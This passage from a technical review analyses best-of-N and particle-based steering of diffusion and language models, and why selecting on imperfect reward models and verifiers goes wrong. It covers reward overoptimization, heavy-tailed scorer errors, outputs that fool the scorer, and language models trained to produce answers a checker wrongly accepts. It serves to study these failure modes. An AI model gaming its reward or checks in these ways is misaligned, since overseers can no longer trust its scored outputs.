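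Dang and colleagues also steered MDLM towards acceptable grammar, toxicity and positive or negative sentiment. Classifiers measured success on these tasks, which have no answer key like GSM8K's. On grammar, best-of-16 reached 97%, while Feynman–Kac steering ranged from 76% to 98% depending on how it filled the masks and whether the model could revise earlier words. On toxicity, best-of-16 reached 11%, and particle Gibbs between 27% and 91%. Particle methods improve most on best-of-N when the unsteered model rarely produces what the user wants.

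With only four texts, particle Gibbs did worse than ordinary steering because the reference takes up one of the four places. These experiments used a single pass, so they don't test whether repeated passes help.

Dang and colleagues report that the final effective sample size rose from 5.6 to 7.8 out of 8 over eight passes, as evidence that repeated passes converge. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because eight near-identical texts would have nearly identical scores, and so an effective sample size close to 8, even if they all descended from one poor ancestor.

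### What the theory guarantees

As the number of particles approaches infinity, the output of Feynman–Kac steering converges to the tilted distribution. Singhal and colleagues note that this is true for any intermediate scores, as long as the weights multiply to the right final factor. Even random intermediate scores would work in the limit, but with four or eight particles they would remove good candidates at random. The theorem for particle Gibbs requires only two particles, but also infinitely many passes and exact estimates of each partial text's value.

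In practice, success depends on how well the method estimates value. Singhal and colleagues tested this on SSD-LM, a text model that adds continuous noise instead of masks. They trained the toxicity classifier on 52,000 examples to score half-finished texts. With eight particles, the share of texts that the held-out classifier labeled toxic rose from 27% to 41%.

For discrete data such as text, exact values would allow exact sampling with a manageable number of calculations. Uehara and colleagues explain that the number of possible next states at each step grows only in proportion to the length of the text, although the number of possible texts grows exponentially. If one token changes at a time, a text of 50 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 2.5 million possible next states. The sampler would need the value of each, and each value is an average over many possible endings. Uehara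 and colleagues suggest approximating the values with gradients, but a black-box scorer provides none.

Some simple scorers rule out efficient sampling altogether, whatever the algorithm. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, work out which ones do so among scorers of the form

$$r(x) = x^\top A x + b^\top x$$

where $x$ is the output as a list of numbers, $A$ is a fixed matrix and $b$ a fixed vector. The answer depends on $A$:

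| Scorer | Can an algorithm sample efficiently? |
|---|---|
| Linear ($A$ is zero) | Yes |
| Rewards the squares of a few linear measurements | Yes, but the cost grows exponentially with the number of measurements |
| Rewards the squares of many measurements | No |
| Penalises the square of even one measurement | No |

"No" assumes that randomised algorithms can't solve NP-complete problems efficiently, which almost all computer scientists believe.

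When the reward is linear, the sampler queries the diffusion network at a shifted input and adds a constant to the output at each noise level. This gives exactly the information that a diffusion model of the tilted distribution would provide, so ordinary sampling then works without further changes. Rewards built from a few squared measurements reduce to the linear case because the exponential of a square can be written as an average of exponentials of linear functions. The algorithm estimates the importance of each linear function on a grid, uses these estimates to pick one at random, and samples with it. The grid has one dimension per measurement, so the computation grows rapidly with the number of measurements.

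The proof for penalties uses a classic puzzle, which is to decide whether the numbers in a list of whole numbers can each be given a plus or minus sign so that they add up to zero. This is possible for 3, 1, 1 and 1, since 3 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 0. For long lists of large numbers, no known algorithm solves the puzzle quickly in every case. Suppose a base model produces random lists of signs, and a scorer heavily penalises the square of the resulting sum. If a solution exists, the tilted distribution puts more than 99% of its probability on solutions, so an efficient sampler would solve the puzzle.

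The penalty in this proof can be extremely large. Moitra and colleagues have not ruled out an algorithm whose running time grows with the size of the penalty, though they doubt one exists. The result also concerns the worst case, and real images may be easier.

All these results assume that the algorithm knows the scorer's formula. The negative results also apply to black-box steering, because an algorithm with the formula can compute any score that a black-box method would request. The positive results offer little help with a judge or a reward model, whose scores are neither linear nor quadratic in the pixels. They also assume a perfect diffusion network. A real network's errors are small on average for the inputs that ordinary sampling produces, but steering can lead to inputs where the errors are much larger.

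## Why selecting on an imperfect score goes wrong

A search for high scores selects overrated outputs along with good ones. Selection alone causes this problem, so it affects any generator paired with a scorer that makes mistakes. Nearly all the experiments that measure the effect used language models, but the same math applies to images and molecules.

### How much of a winning score is error

Write a score as the sum of the output's true quality and the scorer's error:

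$$s = q + e$$

Suppose that across the base model's outputs, $q$ and $e$ are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scorer is then unbiased, because its errors average to zero over these outputs.

The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The best of 16 draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner of best-of-16 has an expected score of about 2.5. Quality and error have identical distributions, so each contributes half of that on average. The winner's true quality is therefore about 1.25 on average, and its score is too high by the same amount. With a perfect scorer, the winner's average quality would be 1.77. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the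 highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for unequal spreads. With both means at zero, an output with score $s$ has an expected quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\,s$$

where $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of quality and error. It follows that best-of-N achieves a fraction of the perfect scorer's gain equal to the correlation between score and quality. That correlation is 0.71 in the example. For GPT-5's ratings of answers to the same prompt, Landesberg measured 0.27, which on these assumptions would reduce the gain from best-of-16 to about 0.48.

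In this model, more candidates always help. Best-of-100 reaches a quality of 1.77, the same as best-of-16 with a perfect scorer, and best-of-1,000 reaches 2.29. The selected candidate's score overstates its quality by more as the number of candidates grows, but a higher score always predicts higher quality.

### The fall that Gao and colleagues found

Real scorers can do worse than this. Gao and colleagues needed far more quality judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label pairs of answers from a GPT-3 language model, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. When best-of-N used a small model as its scorer, true quality rose with N, levelled off and then fell.

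To describe the curve, they measured how far selection had moved the outputs from the base model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does this by averaging a log ratio of probabilities over the selected outputs:

$$D = \sum_x p_N(x)\,\log\frac{p_N(x)}{p(x)}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of output $x$ under the base model and $p_N(x)$ its probability under best-of-N. If every output that selection returns has become ten times as likely, the divergence is $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. The gain in true quality followed

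$$\text{gain} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D}$$

with positive constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fitted to each scorer. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is gone by $d = \alpha/\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to N = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data led to better results.

They point out that independent bell-curve errors can't produce a fall. Their main explanation is that strong selection picks answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping.

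### Heavy-tailed errors and outputs that fool the scorer

Extreme errors are very rare under a bell curve. Suppose the errors instead follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which also has a single central hump but produces extreme values much more often. If an output scores 10, bell-curve errors make an even split between quality and error about 70 billion times as likely as average quality plus ten points of error. With t-distributed errors, the second explanation is about 20,000 times as likely as the first, so a very high score is a sign of a large error.

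Quality can also fall when nearly all the errors follow the bell curve. Suppose one output in 1,000 is an exception, with only average quality but a higher score than any ordinary output. Best-of-N returns such an output whenever the candidates include one, which happens with probability $1 - 0.999^N$, or 1.6% at N = 16 and 63% at N = 1,000.

The table shows the expected true quality of the winner in each case, measured in standard deviations above the base model's average.

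| N | Perfect scorer | Bell-curve errors | Heavy-tailed errors | One fooling output in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 0.87 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.72 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

Quality peaks at around 20 candidates with heavy-tailed errors and around 130 with fooling outputs. The t-distribution also has a wider spread than the bell curve, which explains part of the gap at small N but not the later decline. The average score rises with N throughout the table, so it doesn't reveal the decline. With heavy-tailed errors and 1,000 candidates, the winner has an average score of about 14 and an average quality of 0.35.

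*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) The paper considers a search that accepts any output scoring above a threshold, which is also the target Zhu and colleagues mostly used for steering. It assumes that the scorer's errors are independent of quality. If the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than quality does, raising the threshold eventually returns the average quality of accepted outputs to that of the base model. If the errors' tails are light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps rising.

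Light-tailed errors can still mislead selection if they depend on quality. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a standard bell curve. The scorer is exact except on outputs within one standard deviation of average quality, where its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality, yet scores above 6 come from ordinary outputs more than a million times as often as from excellent ones.

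Kwa and colleagues also checked two language reward models for heavy tails. Scores from the larger one, which has 7 billion parameters, looked light-tailed on 16,000 texts written by a chat model. On random strings of tokens, the evidence was ambiguous. They also searched for token strings with unusually high scores and found only small gains. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed, and the tests did not cover image reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the fall Gao and colleagues observed came from errors that depend on quality.

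A judge that returns a probability or a rating out of 100 can't have heavy-tailed errors, because its scores have a maximum. It can still give a bad output 99 out of 100, so the last column of the table is more relevant for judges.

### Being wrong only at the top

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. Rank the base model's outputs by score and let $u$ be an output's position, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. If $q(u)$ is the average quality at that position, the winner's expected quality is

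$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

As N grows, the factor $N u^{N-1}$ concentrates near $u = 1$, so the scorer's accuracy on typical outputs matters less. The winner comes from the top 5% of scores 56% of the time with 16 candidates and 92% of the time with 50.

Khalaf and colleagues tested a scorer with this weakness on 60,000 answers that a small language model, Pythia-1.4B, gave to one prompt. The scores equalled true quality except in a top slice, where higher scores meant lower quality. Even when that slice was only the top 5%, a gentler selection rule, tuned with access to true quality, did 10% better than best-of-N with about 50 or more candidates.

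They also state a theorem that true quality under best-of-N changes direction at most once as N grows. As stated, the theorem is too broad. Suppose outputs are good if their scores fall between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top thousandth, and worthless otherwise. The chance that the winner is good is 40% at N = 1, 61% at N = 3, 10% at N = 100 and over 99% at N = 10,000, so it changes direction twice. The theorem does hold when $q(u)$ itself changes direction at most once, as when a scorer is reliable up to some level and misleading above it.

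### Scorers that only accept or reject

With a yes-or-no scorer, best-of-N picks at random among the accepted candidates. A larger N makes it more likely that at least one candidate is accepted, but it doesn't change the chance that an accepted candidate is correct, so quality levels off and does not fall. Where it levels off depends heavily on how hard the prompt is. Suppose the scorer accepts every correct output, and 1% of the base model's outputs are wrong but still accepted. Then about 3% of accepted outputs are wrong if the model is correct 30% of the time, but about 91% are wrong if it is correct only 0.1% of the time.

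During training, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong can grow, because the model learns to produce whatever the scorer accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses this for language models trained with automatic checks of their answers. If acceptance rises from 60% to 80% while the wrong share of accepted answers rises from 10% to 40%, the reward goes up by a third, but the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct falls from 54% to 48%.

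Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can tell from the checker's verdicts which accepted answers are wrong, or whether any are, however complete the training record is, because the record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. This part of the argument doesn't depend on training, so it also applies to search. A search's log of scores would look the same whether its winner was excellent or had fooled the scorer.

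### What limits the damage from best-of-N

Every candidate in best-of-N is an ordinary draw from the base model, so the method can return a certain kind of output only if one turns up among N ordinary draws. For any set of outputs $A$,

$$p_N(A) \le 1 - (1 - p(A))^N \le N\,p(A)$$

Picking the highest-scoring of N samples multiplies the probability of any kind of output by at most N, regardless of the scorer. If one output in a million gets a wrongly high score, picking from 400 samples returns such an output at most 0.04% of the time.

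The divergence from the base model has a limit too. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that

$$D \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Earlier papers, including the one by Gao and colleagues, had treated this limit as the exact value. It is nearly exact when each individual output is very improbable, as with most images, but can be far off for a model with few possible outputs. With two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, however large N is. The limit grows slowly with N, from 1.84 for 16 candidates to 5.91 for 1,000. Beirami and colleagues credit later work with extending the result to continuous outputs such as those of diffusion models.

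That later work is Mroueh (2024), *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, which also converts divergence into a limit on the score. If the base model's scores have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, the average score can rise by at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$, where $D$ is the divergence and $\sigma$ measures the spread of those scores. For best-of-16, the limit is 1.92 standard deviations, and the actual gain is 1.77 if the scores follow a bell curve. The gain in true quality is smaller because of the scorer's errors.

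How much smaller depends on how large the errors are on the outputs that selection favours. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the loss using only the scorer's typical error $\delta$, the square root of its average squared error on ordinary outputs. Selection can multiply the average squared error by at most N, so the typical error on the winner is at most $\sqrt{N}\,\delta$. The winner's expected shortfall from the best achievable quality then has two parts:

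$$\text{shortfall} \lesssim \frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\delta$$

$C$ is larger when the base model rarely produces excellent outputs. More candidates make the first part shrink and the second grow. The full formula also includes a logarithm and the range of the scores.

Suppose a scorer on a scale from 0 to 1 rates every output correctly except one in 1,000, which it rates 1 when the true quality is 0. Its typical error is 0.03, which looks excellent in an ordinary accuracy test. At N = 1,000, however, the second part of the bound reaches 1, the full range of the scale, and the search returns a misrated output 63% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that for large N, best-of-N in some cases loses about as much as the second part of the bound allows. These losses come from improbable answers that the scorer misjudges. In their tests on the GSM8K arithmetic problems, accuracy with one reward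 model rose and then fell as N increased.

The amount of data behind a reward model also limits what selection can gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that when true quality follows a bell curve, the gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D,\ \log(1+2\pi M)\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of human comparisons used in training, $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality, and $\pi$ is the fraction of possible outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $D$ passes the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this ceiling. If $M$ is 300,000 and $\pi$ is one in a thousand, the logarithm is 6.4, a divergence that best-of-N reaches at about 1,600 candidates. Because the data enter through a logarithm, doubling that figure to 12.8 would take about 600 times as many comparisons. Aouad and colleagues tested this scaling on language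 reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and it explained at least 97% of the variation in true quality.

### Why a small KL divergence isn't always safe

Many training methods penalise divergence from the base model to keep outputs away from the scorer's mistakes. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail completely when the errors have heavy tails. With the t-distributed errors from earlier, about one output in a billion scores above 1,000, and these outputs are of average quality. Raising their combined probability to 1% adds more than 10 points to the average score. The resulting divergence is only about 0.15, less than a tenth of the limit for best-of-16. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average score by at most 0.55.

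Making this move would require multiplying some probabilities by 10 million, which best-of-N can't do. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a broad family of distributions, the expected score from best-of-N grows no faster than $(\log N)^{1/\theta}$, where $\theta$ is 2 for a bell curve and below 1 for heavy tails. Between 16 and 1,000 candidates, that quantity grows about sixfold with $\theta = 0.5$ and 1.6-fold for a bell curve. This limits how inflated the scores become, but the winning candidate's quality can still fall back to average.

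Zhang and colleagues also trained a language model with a KL penalty, after raising the scorer's outputs to the sixth power or higher to give them heavy tails. Quality, as measured by a stronger held-out reward model, rose and then collapsed. This transformation keeps the scores in the same order, so it would have no effect on best-of-N, but it would affect a method that targets the tilted distribution.

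### Searches that build on earlier winners

The N-fold limit doesn't apply to zero-order search, trust-region search or ZeNO, because each round starts from noises that did well in the previous one. Suppose a fooling output needs ten unusual features, each of which raises the score, and at every stage one variant in 20 gains the next feature and keeps the earlier ones. Independent draws with the same odds for each feature would need about $20^{10}$ candidates, or 10 trillion. A search that makes 20 variants per round and keeps the best noise found so far would need about 300 candidates.

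The number of candidates is therefore a poor guide to how far such a search can move from the base model. A trust-region search that scores 400 pictures can return one that would almost never appear among 400 independent draws. Rescaling the noise to its normal length doesn't prevent this. Staying close to one starting noise may delay the search in finding the scorer's mistakes, as Ma and colleagues hoped, but it doesn't limit the distance from the base model the way the number of independent draws does.

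Selection during denoising has a limit, but a very loose one. If a method such as SVDD keeps the best of 16 candidates at each of 32 steps, each choice can multiply a probability by up to 16, so the whole run can multiply it by up to $16^{32}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. The limit on the divergence is 59, compared with 5.2 for best-of-512, which scores the same number of candidates. Real searches stay below these maximums, but the procedure doesn't guarantee by how much.

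### Does an unchanged base model make steering safe?

Steering is in some ways safer than fine-tuning. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a bad scorer does the model no lasting harm. Best-of-N also can't return anything the base model couldn't have produced unaided, and with a small N it rarely returns anything very unusual.

Users receive the selected outputs, which can be bad even if the model is not. Gao and colleagues compared best-of-N, which leaves the weights unchanged, with reinforcement learning, which changes them. With both methods, true quality rose and then fell, and the relationship between the scorer's ratings and true quality was similar. Leaving the weights unchanged gave no advantage in peak quality, which was higher with reinforcement learning.

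Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) give an extreme case in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*. They used a vision-language model that, without steering, answered 63.4% of multiple-choice science questions correctly, and paired it with an artificial scorer whose accuracy they could set. When the system followed the scorer completely, its accuracy exactly matched the scorer's. A scorer that was right 20% of the time would therefore reduce the system's accuracy to 20%, even though the model's weights were unchanged.

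## How images come to exploit reward models and simple metrics

When image searches exploit their scorers, the results have ranged from blank white pictures to attractive ones that miss part of the prompt. The harm takes three forms. A set of outputs can lose variety even though each one is good. An output can improve in the quality that the scorer measures and get worse in others. Or an output can be plainly wrong and still score well. A picture of the wrong thing is useless to anyone, while a loss of variety may not matter to someone who needs only one picture.

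### Brightness and file size

The crudest scorers measure one simple property and ignore the prompt. Ramesh and Mardani used two of these to test their searches. One is brightness, the average over the picture of

$$0.2126\,R + 0.7152\,G + 0.0722\,B$$

where $R$, $G$ and $B$ are the red, green and blue values from 0 to 1, so a black picture scores 0 and a white one scores 1. The other is compressibility, which rises as the picture's JPEG file gets smaller. A picture in a single flat colour compresses to almost nothing.

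With large step sizes, both zero-order and epsilon-greedy search occasionally found these extremes, producing completely white pictures when maximising brightness and single-colour pictures when maximising compressibility. Ramesh and Mardani explain that large steps can take the noise far outside the range the generator was trained on, where the output no longer follows the prompt. They report the problem only for scorers that ignore the prompt, suggest that it could count as "extreme efficacy", and recommend smaller steps.

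Their main results suggest that smaller steps don't fully solve the problem. At the recommended step size, epsilon-greedy search raised the average brightness of small ImageNet pictures from 0.50 to 0.98, while best-of-4 reached only 0.58. A white picture with an object of half brightness covering a tenth of it would average 0.95, so most of the epsilon-greedy pictures must have been white nearly everywhere.

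On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the same search raised brightness from 0.48 to 0.71, and the pictures still had recognisable subjects. Ramesh and Mardani chose prompts to conflict with the scorer, such as a black lizard for brightness and a fern with hundreds of leaves for compressibility. They noticed that the search repeatedly hid the subject or made it smaller to raise either score. For compressibility, it also blurred the picture or turned a photograph into a cartoon. They describe the results as faithful to the prompts, but they measured only the scores that guided the search.

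Both scorers measure their property correctly, but a user who asks for a bright picture of a lizard also wants the lizard, and the score doesn't depend on whether the image contains one.

### Classifiers and the loss of variety

Ma and colleagues encountered a different problem when they scored images with classifiers built on CLIP and DINO, two general-purpose image-recognition networks. Their generator made pictures of a requested ImageNet category, such as a Siberian husky, and best-of-N kept the picture that a classifier matched most strongly to that category.

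As the number of candidates grew, the Inception Score, a standard measure of quality that is high when a separate classifier confidently recognises the pictures, kept improving. The FID, another standard measure, which compares the statistics of the whole set with those of real photographs, suddenly got worse after a certain amount of search. To find out why, Ma and colleagues measured precision, the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones, and recall, the share of real pictures that the generated set covers. Precision rose and recall fell, so the individual pictures looked more realistic while the set covered less of the variety in real photographs. They called this "verifier hacking", by analogy with reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

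The name covers a loss of variety that can happen even when the scorer makes no mistakes. Each search aims for the most recognisable husky it can find, and the most recognisable huskies tend to look alike. A score for a single picture cannot reflect how similar that picture is to the others in the set.

Zero-order search lost less variety because each result stayed close to its own random starting noise, but this depended on taking small steps. With larger steps, it reached its best Inception Score, but the FID began to worsen after about 1,000 network evaluations. Ma and colleagues also tried choosing each picture by its effect on the FID of the whole set, which improved the FID. Because that experiment used FID both to choose the pictures and to evaluate them, it shows only that a score for the whole set can guide a search.

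With search, the short proteins that Schweiger and colleagues generated became more similar to known proteins and to one another. On a scale where 1 is an identical shape, their average similarity to known proteins was 0.70 without search, 0.85 with best-of-N, 0.89 with trust-region search and 0.92 with CMA-ES. CMA-ES also produced the fewest distinct structural groups per designable protein, at 0.19. Schweiger and colleagues suggest that few short proteins are easy to design and that these share similar features. If so, some loss of variety is unavoidable in meeting the goal. Results for backbones of 100 amino acids fit this explanation, since trust-region search left their similarity to known proteins unchanged at 0.86.

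### Qualities that the scorer leaves out

Text-to-image models make it easier to see what a search sacrifices, because a picture has to both look good and match its prompt. Ma and colleagues searched for each quality separately when they compared best-of-96 with zero-order search on FLUX, using DrawBench. Their predictor of visual appeal is a weighted sum of CLIP's image features and, unlike CLIPScore, doesn't use the prompt.

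| Search | Scorer | Visual appeal | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Best-of-96 | Visual appeal | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| Zero-order | Visual appeal | 6.33 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 85.90 |
| Best-of-96 | CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| Zero-order | CLIPScore | 5.72 | 0.81 | 1.16 | 85.48 |
| Best-of-96 | ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |

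Searching for visual appeal raised the visual appeal score by 10% and lowered CLIPScore by about 3%. Searching for CLIPScore raised it by 15% and lowered visual appeal by about 2%. Ma and colleagues also count this as verifier hacking, though the losses are small and the table gives no margins of error. Gemini's average rating rose in every search, but that average can hide weak accuracy to the prompt, as in the comparison of PixArt-Σ with FLUX.

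If visual appeal were unrelated to accuracy, choosing the most attractive of 96 pictures would leave accuracy unchanged on average. A fall in accuracy means that FLUX's more attractive pictures tend to match their prompts slightly less well. Ma and colleagues think this is because the predictor favours highly stylised images.

Their results on T2I-CompBench, which scores qualities such as texture and position separately, show a larger loss. Choosing the most attractive of 64 pictures lowered the texture score from 0.629 to 0.583, whereas choosing by CLIPScore raised it to 0.701. FLUX could therefore produce better textures within the same budget, but choosing by attractiveness did not select them. It also lowered the score for complex prompts from 0.360 to 0.347, though it raised the position score from 0.243 to 0.259.

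A scorer that uses the prompt can still favour a caricature of it. When Ramesh and Mardani searched for images with high CLIP scores, the results emphasised their subjects' distinctive features, which the two researchers count as a success. One of their examples is the "unique red nose" of a red wolf, but real red wolves have dark noses and are named for their reddish fur. If the nose in the picture was red, the search may have matched the word "red" better than it matched the animal.

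Yeh and colleagues tested Sampling Demons with four scorers and rated the results with all four. *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (2026), which introduces a different steering method, gives the usual reason for such cross-checks, which is that if a gain came from exploiting one reward model, scores from similar models should get worse. The table also includes DOODL, which follows the scorer's gradient back through the sampler. All rows use Stable Diffusion 1.4.

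| Method | Scorer | Visual appeal | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | none | 5.34 | 0.00 | 0.202 | 0.216 |
| Sampling Demons | Visual appeal | 7.35 | −0.03 | 0.211 | 0.257 |
| Sampling Demons | ImageReward | 5.96 | 1.95 | 0.216 | 0.286 |
| Sampling Demons | PickScore | 6.14 | 1.39 | 0.245 | 0.312 |
| Sampling Demons | HPSv2 | 5.98 | 1.51 | 0.228 | 0.367 |
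| DOODL | Visual appeal | 5.59 | −0.68 | 0.197 | 0.221 |
| DOODL | PickScore | 5.21 | −0.12 | 0.204 | 0.220 |

Steering for visual appeal raised the visual appeal score by two points but barely changed the average ImageReward score. The standard deviation of ImageReward rose from 0.95 to 1.24, so some pictures probably improved while others got worse. Steering with any of the three reward models that use the prompt raised all four scores.

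PickScore and HPSv2 also rose when the scorer was a predictor of visual appeal, so the pictures may have improved in ways that people would notice. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the averages come from only about ten prompts and all three models could share the same mistakes. PickScore and HPSv2 are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, and the predictor uses CLIP features. ImageReward is built on a different network, BLIP.

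Yeh and colleagues also asked 101 people to rank pictures. The pictures steered for visual appeal matched their prompts less well than those steered with the other scorers, but each ranking used only three sets of pictures.

Fine-tuning produces more obvious cases of neglect. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that backgrounds became simpler or disappeared, and the same structures kept recurring, when training rewarded automatic checks such as GenEval's, which test only for the requested objects and their properties. This sometimes happened very early in training. Training on human-preference scores instead led to recurring styles, colours and layouts. Fine-tuning changes the model over many updates, so it can go further than a search for one picture, but a search guided by GenEval's detector would not be rewarded for keeping the background either.

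### Pictures that match neither class

*When Inference-Time Reward Steering Hacks the Reward*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, gives the clearest example of plainly wrong pictures getting high scores. The generator is set to produce one ImageNet category, but the prompt used to steer it names another. For example, the generator might be set to produce a panda while the reward model HPSv2 scores how well the picture matches a prompt for a lion. The study covers 50 such pairs, from closely related categories to very different ones, and measures how far apart the two categories in each pair are by comparing CLIP's representations of their names.

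For closely related categories, the steering worked. In the panda example, a held-out classifier gave the results an average probability of 0.81 of showing a lion. Beyond a certain distance between the categories, the outcome changed. HPSv2 still gave the pictures 0.34, close to its score when the generator's category and the prompt agreed, but every other check disagreed:

- Two held-out classifiers gave the prompt's category a probability of only about 0.14.
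- ImageReward averaged −0.71, compared with +0.30 when category and prompt agreed.
- In the internal representation of DINOv2, a newer version of DINO, the pictures were far from real examples of both categories.

The DINOv2 result shows that the steering changed the pictures into something that resembled neither category. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the steering failed and left ordinary pictures of the original category. The same pattern appeared when PickScore replaced HPSv2 as the scorer.

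The study treats its four checks as proxies rather than ground truth because they all depend on networks with CLIP-style pretraining. It is also presented as a case study of a single generator.

The study steers by gradient, which is a more important limit for black-box steering. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) also describes this kind of gradient guidance as prone to reward hacking. The results reveal a weakness in HPSv2 and PickScore, but they don't show that a black-box search would find it. A generator set to produce pandas would give best-of-N mostly pandas to choose from, and few if any of these strange hybrids.

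### Does search without gradients resist exploitation?

Several papers say or imply that gradient-free search helps prevent reward hacking. Yeh and colleagues write that avoiding gradients makes Sampling Demons more resistant to it. Ramesh and Mardani go further, saying that gradient-free search avoids mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of output. Ma and colleagues argue more narrowly that search leaves the model unchanged, so the selected pictures stay within the distribution it learned.

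The proposed mechanism comes from research on adversarial attacks, which change an image too slightly for a person to notice but make a classifier confidently wrong. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that reward hacking in diffusion fine-tuning works the same way, with small changes inflating the score without adding meaningful content. Kim and colleagues similarly warn that gradients can reflect "spurious local sensitivities" of the scorer instead of real improvements.

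A simple model shows why a black-box search would struggle to do this. Suppose a scorer adds up the 786,432 colour values of a 512-by-512 picture, giving each a weight of $+w$ or $-w$ in an irregular pattern. The gradient reveals the whole pattern, so changing every value by a tiny amount $\delta$ in the direction its weight favours raises the score by $786{,}432\,w\delta$. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical change in score is $\sqrt{786{,}432}\,w\delta$, or about $887\,w\delta$. The best of 400 random attempts gains about three times that, which is about 1/300 of the gain from the single gradient step. A noise search is even harder, because it can't set pixel values directly and the generator may never produce the required pattern.

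This argument covers only errors that depend on a precise pattern across many pixels. Brightness is nearly the same kind of scorer, except that all its weights are positive. Raising it takes no precise pattern, and a generator's ordinary outputs already differ in brightness, so a search can easily find brighter ones. For the same reasons, it can easily find stylised pictures, plain backgrounds and hidden subjects.

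The direct comparisons are weaker evidence about exploitation than they seem. Yeh and colleagues base their claim on the cross-scorer table, in which DOODL lowered ImageReward by 0.68 when steering for visual appeal. But DOODL raised visual appeal by only 0.25, and when it steered by PickScore, that score rose by just 0.002. Exploitation is a rise in score that comes from the scorer's errors, and here the scores hardly rose. DOODL seems to have damaged the pictures for little gain. In a separate experiment on animal prompts, it reached visual-appeal scores comparable to those of Sampling Demons, but Yeh and colleagues report no cross-check for those pictures. A fair test would compare the two methods at the same target score.

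The molecule experiments by Schweiger and colleagues have the same problem, because the gradient method, OC-Flow, did worse than best-of-N on both the target properties and stability. Schweiger and colleagues suggest that the gradients of the different property predictors conflicted. OC-Flow also scored far below best-of-400 on images, with an ImageReward of only 0.42 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. These results are good reasons to prefer search to OC-Flow, but they don't show that search exploits a scorer less when both methods reach high scores.

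Kim and colleagues ran a small experiment in which the correct distribution was known. Their data formed three clusters with different rewards, and the tilted distribution would place 67% of the samples in one of them. ZeNO placed 70% there. A gradient method placed 38% there because it tended to follow the gradient to the nearest cluster. The reward had no errors, so the experiment tested whether each method could reach the right cluster, not whether it would exploit a mistake in the reward.

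The claim about mode collapse has the least support. Ramesh and Mardani cite Yeh and colleagues for it. The relevant proof in that work concerns the softmax rule for mixing noises. With tiny steps and an infinite $\tau$, this rule weights every noise equally and sampling follows the unsteered model's distribution, but the scores then have no influence. For steering, Yeh and colleagues recommend setting $\tau$ close to zero with this rule, though they mostly use the tanh rule. Ramesh and Mardani did not measure variety across a set of images, and their searches sometimes produced blank ones.

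Ma and colleagues' claim is better supported for best-of-N. The N-fold limit on that method is consistent with the small losses on DrawBench, but it doesn't prevent the loss of variety they found on ImageNet, and it doesn't apply to zero-order search. Zero-order search stays near the starting noise, but this didn't visibly protect it on DrawBench, where searching for visual appeal lowered CLIPScore to 0.69, the same as with best-of-96.

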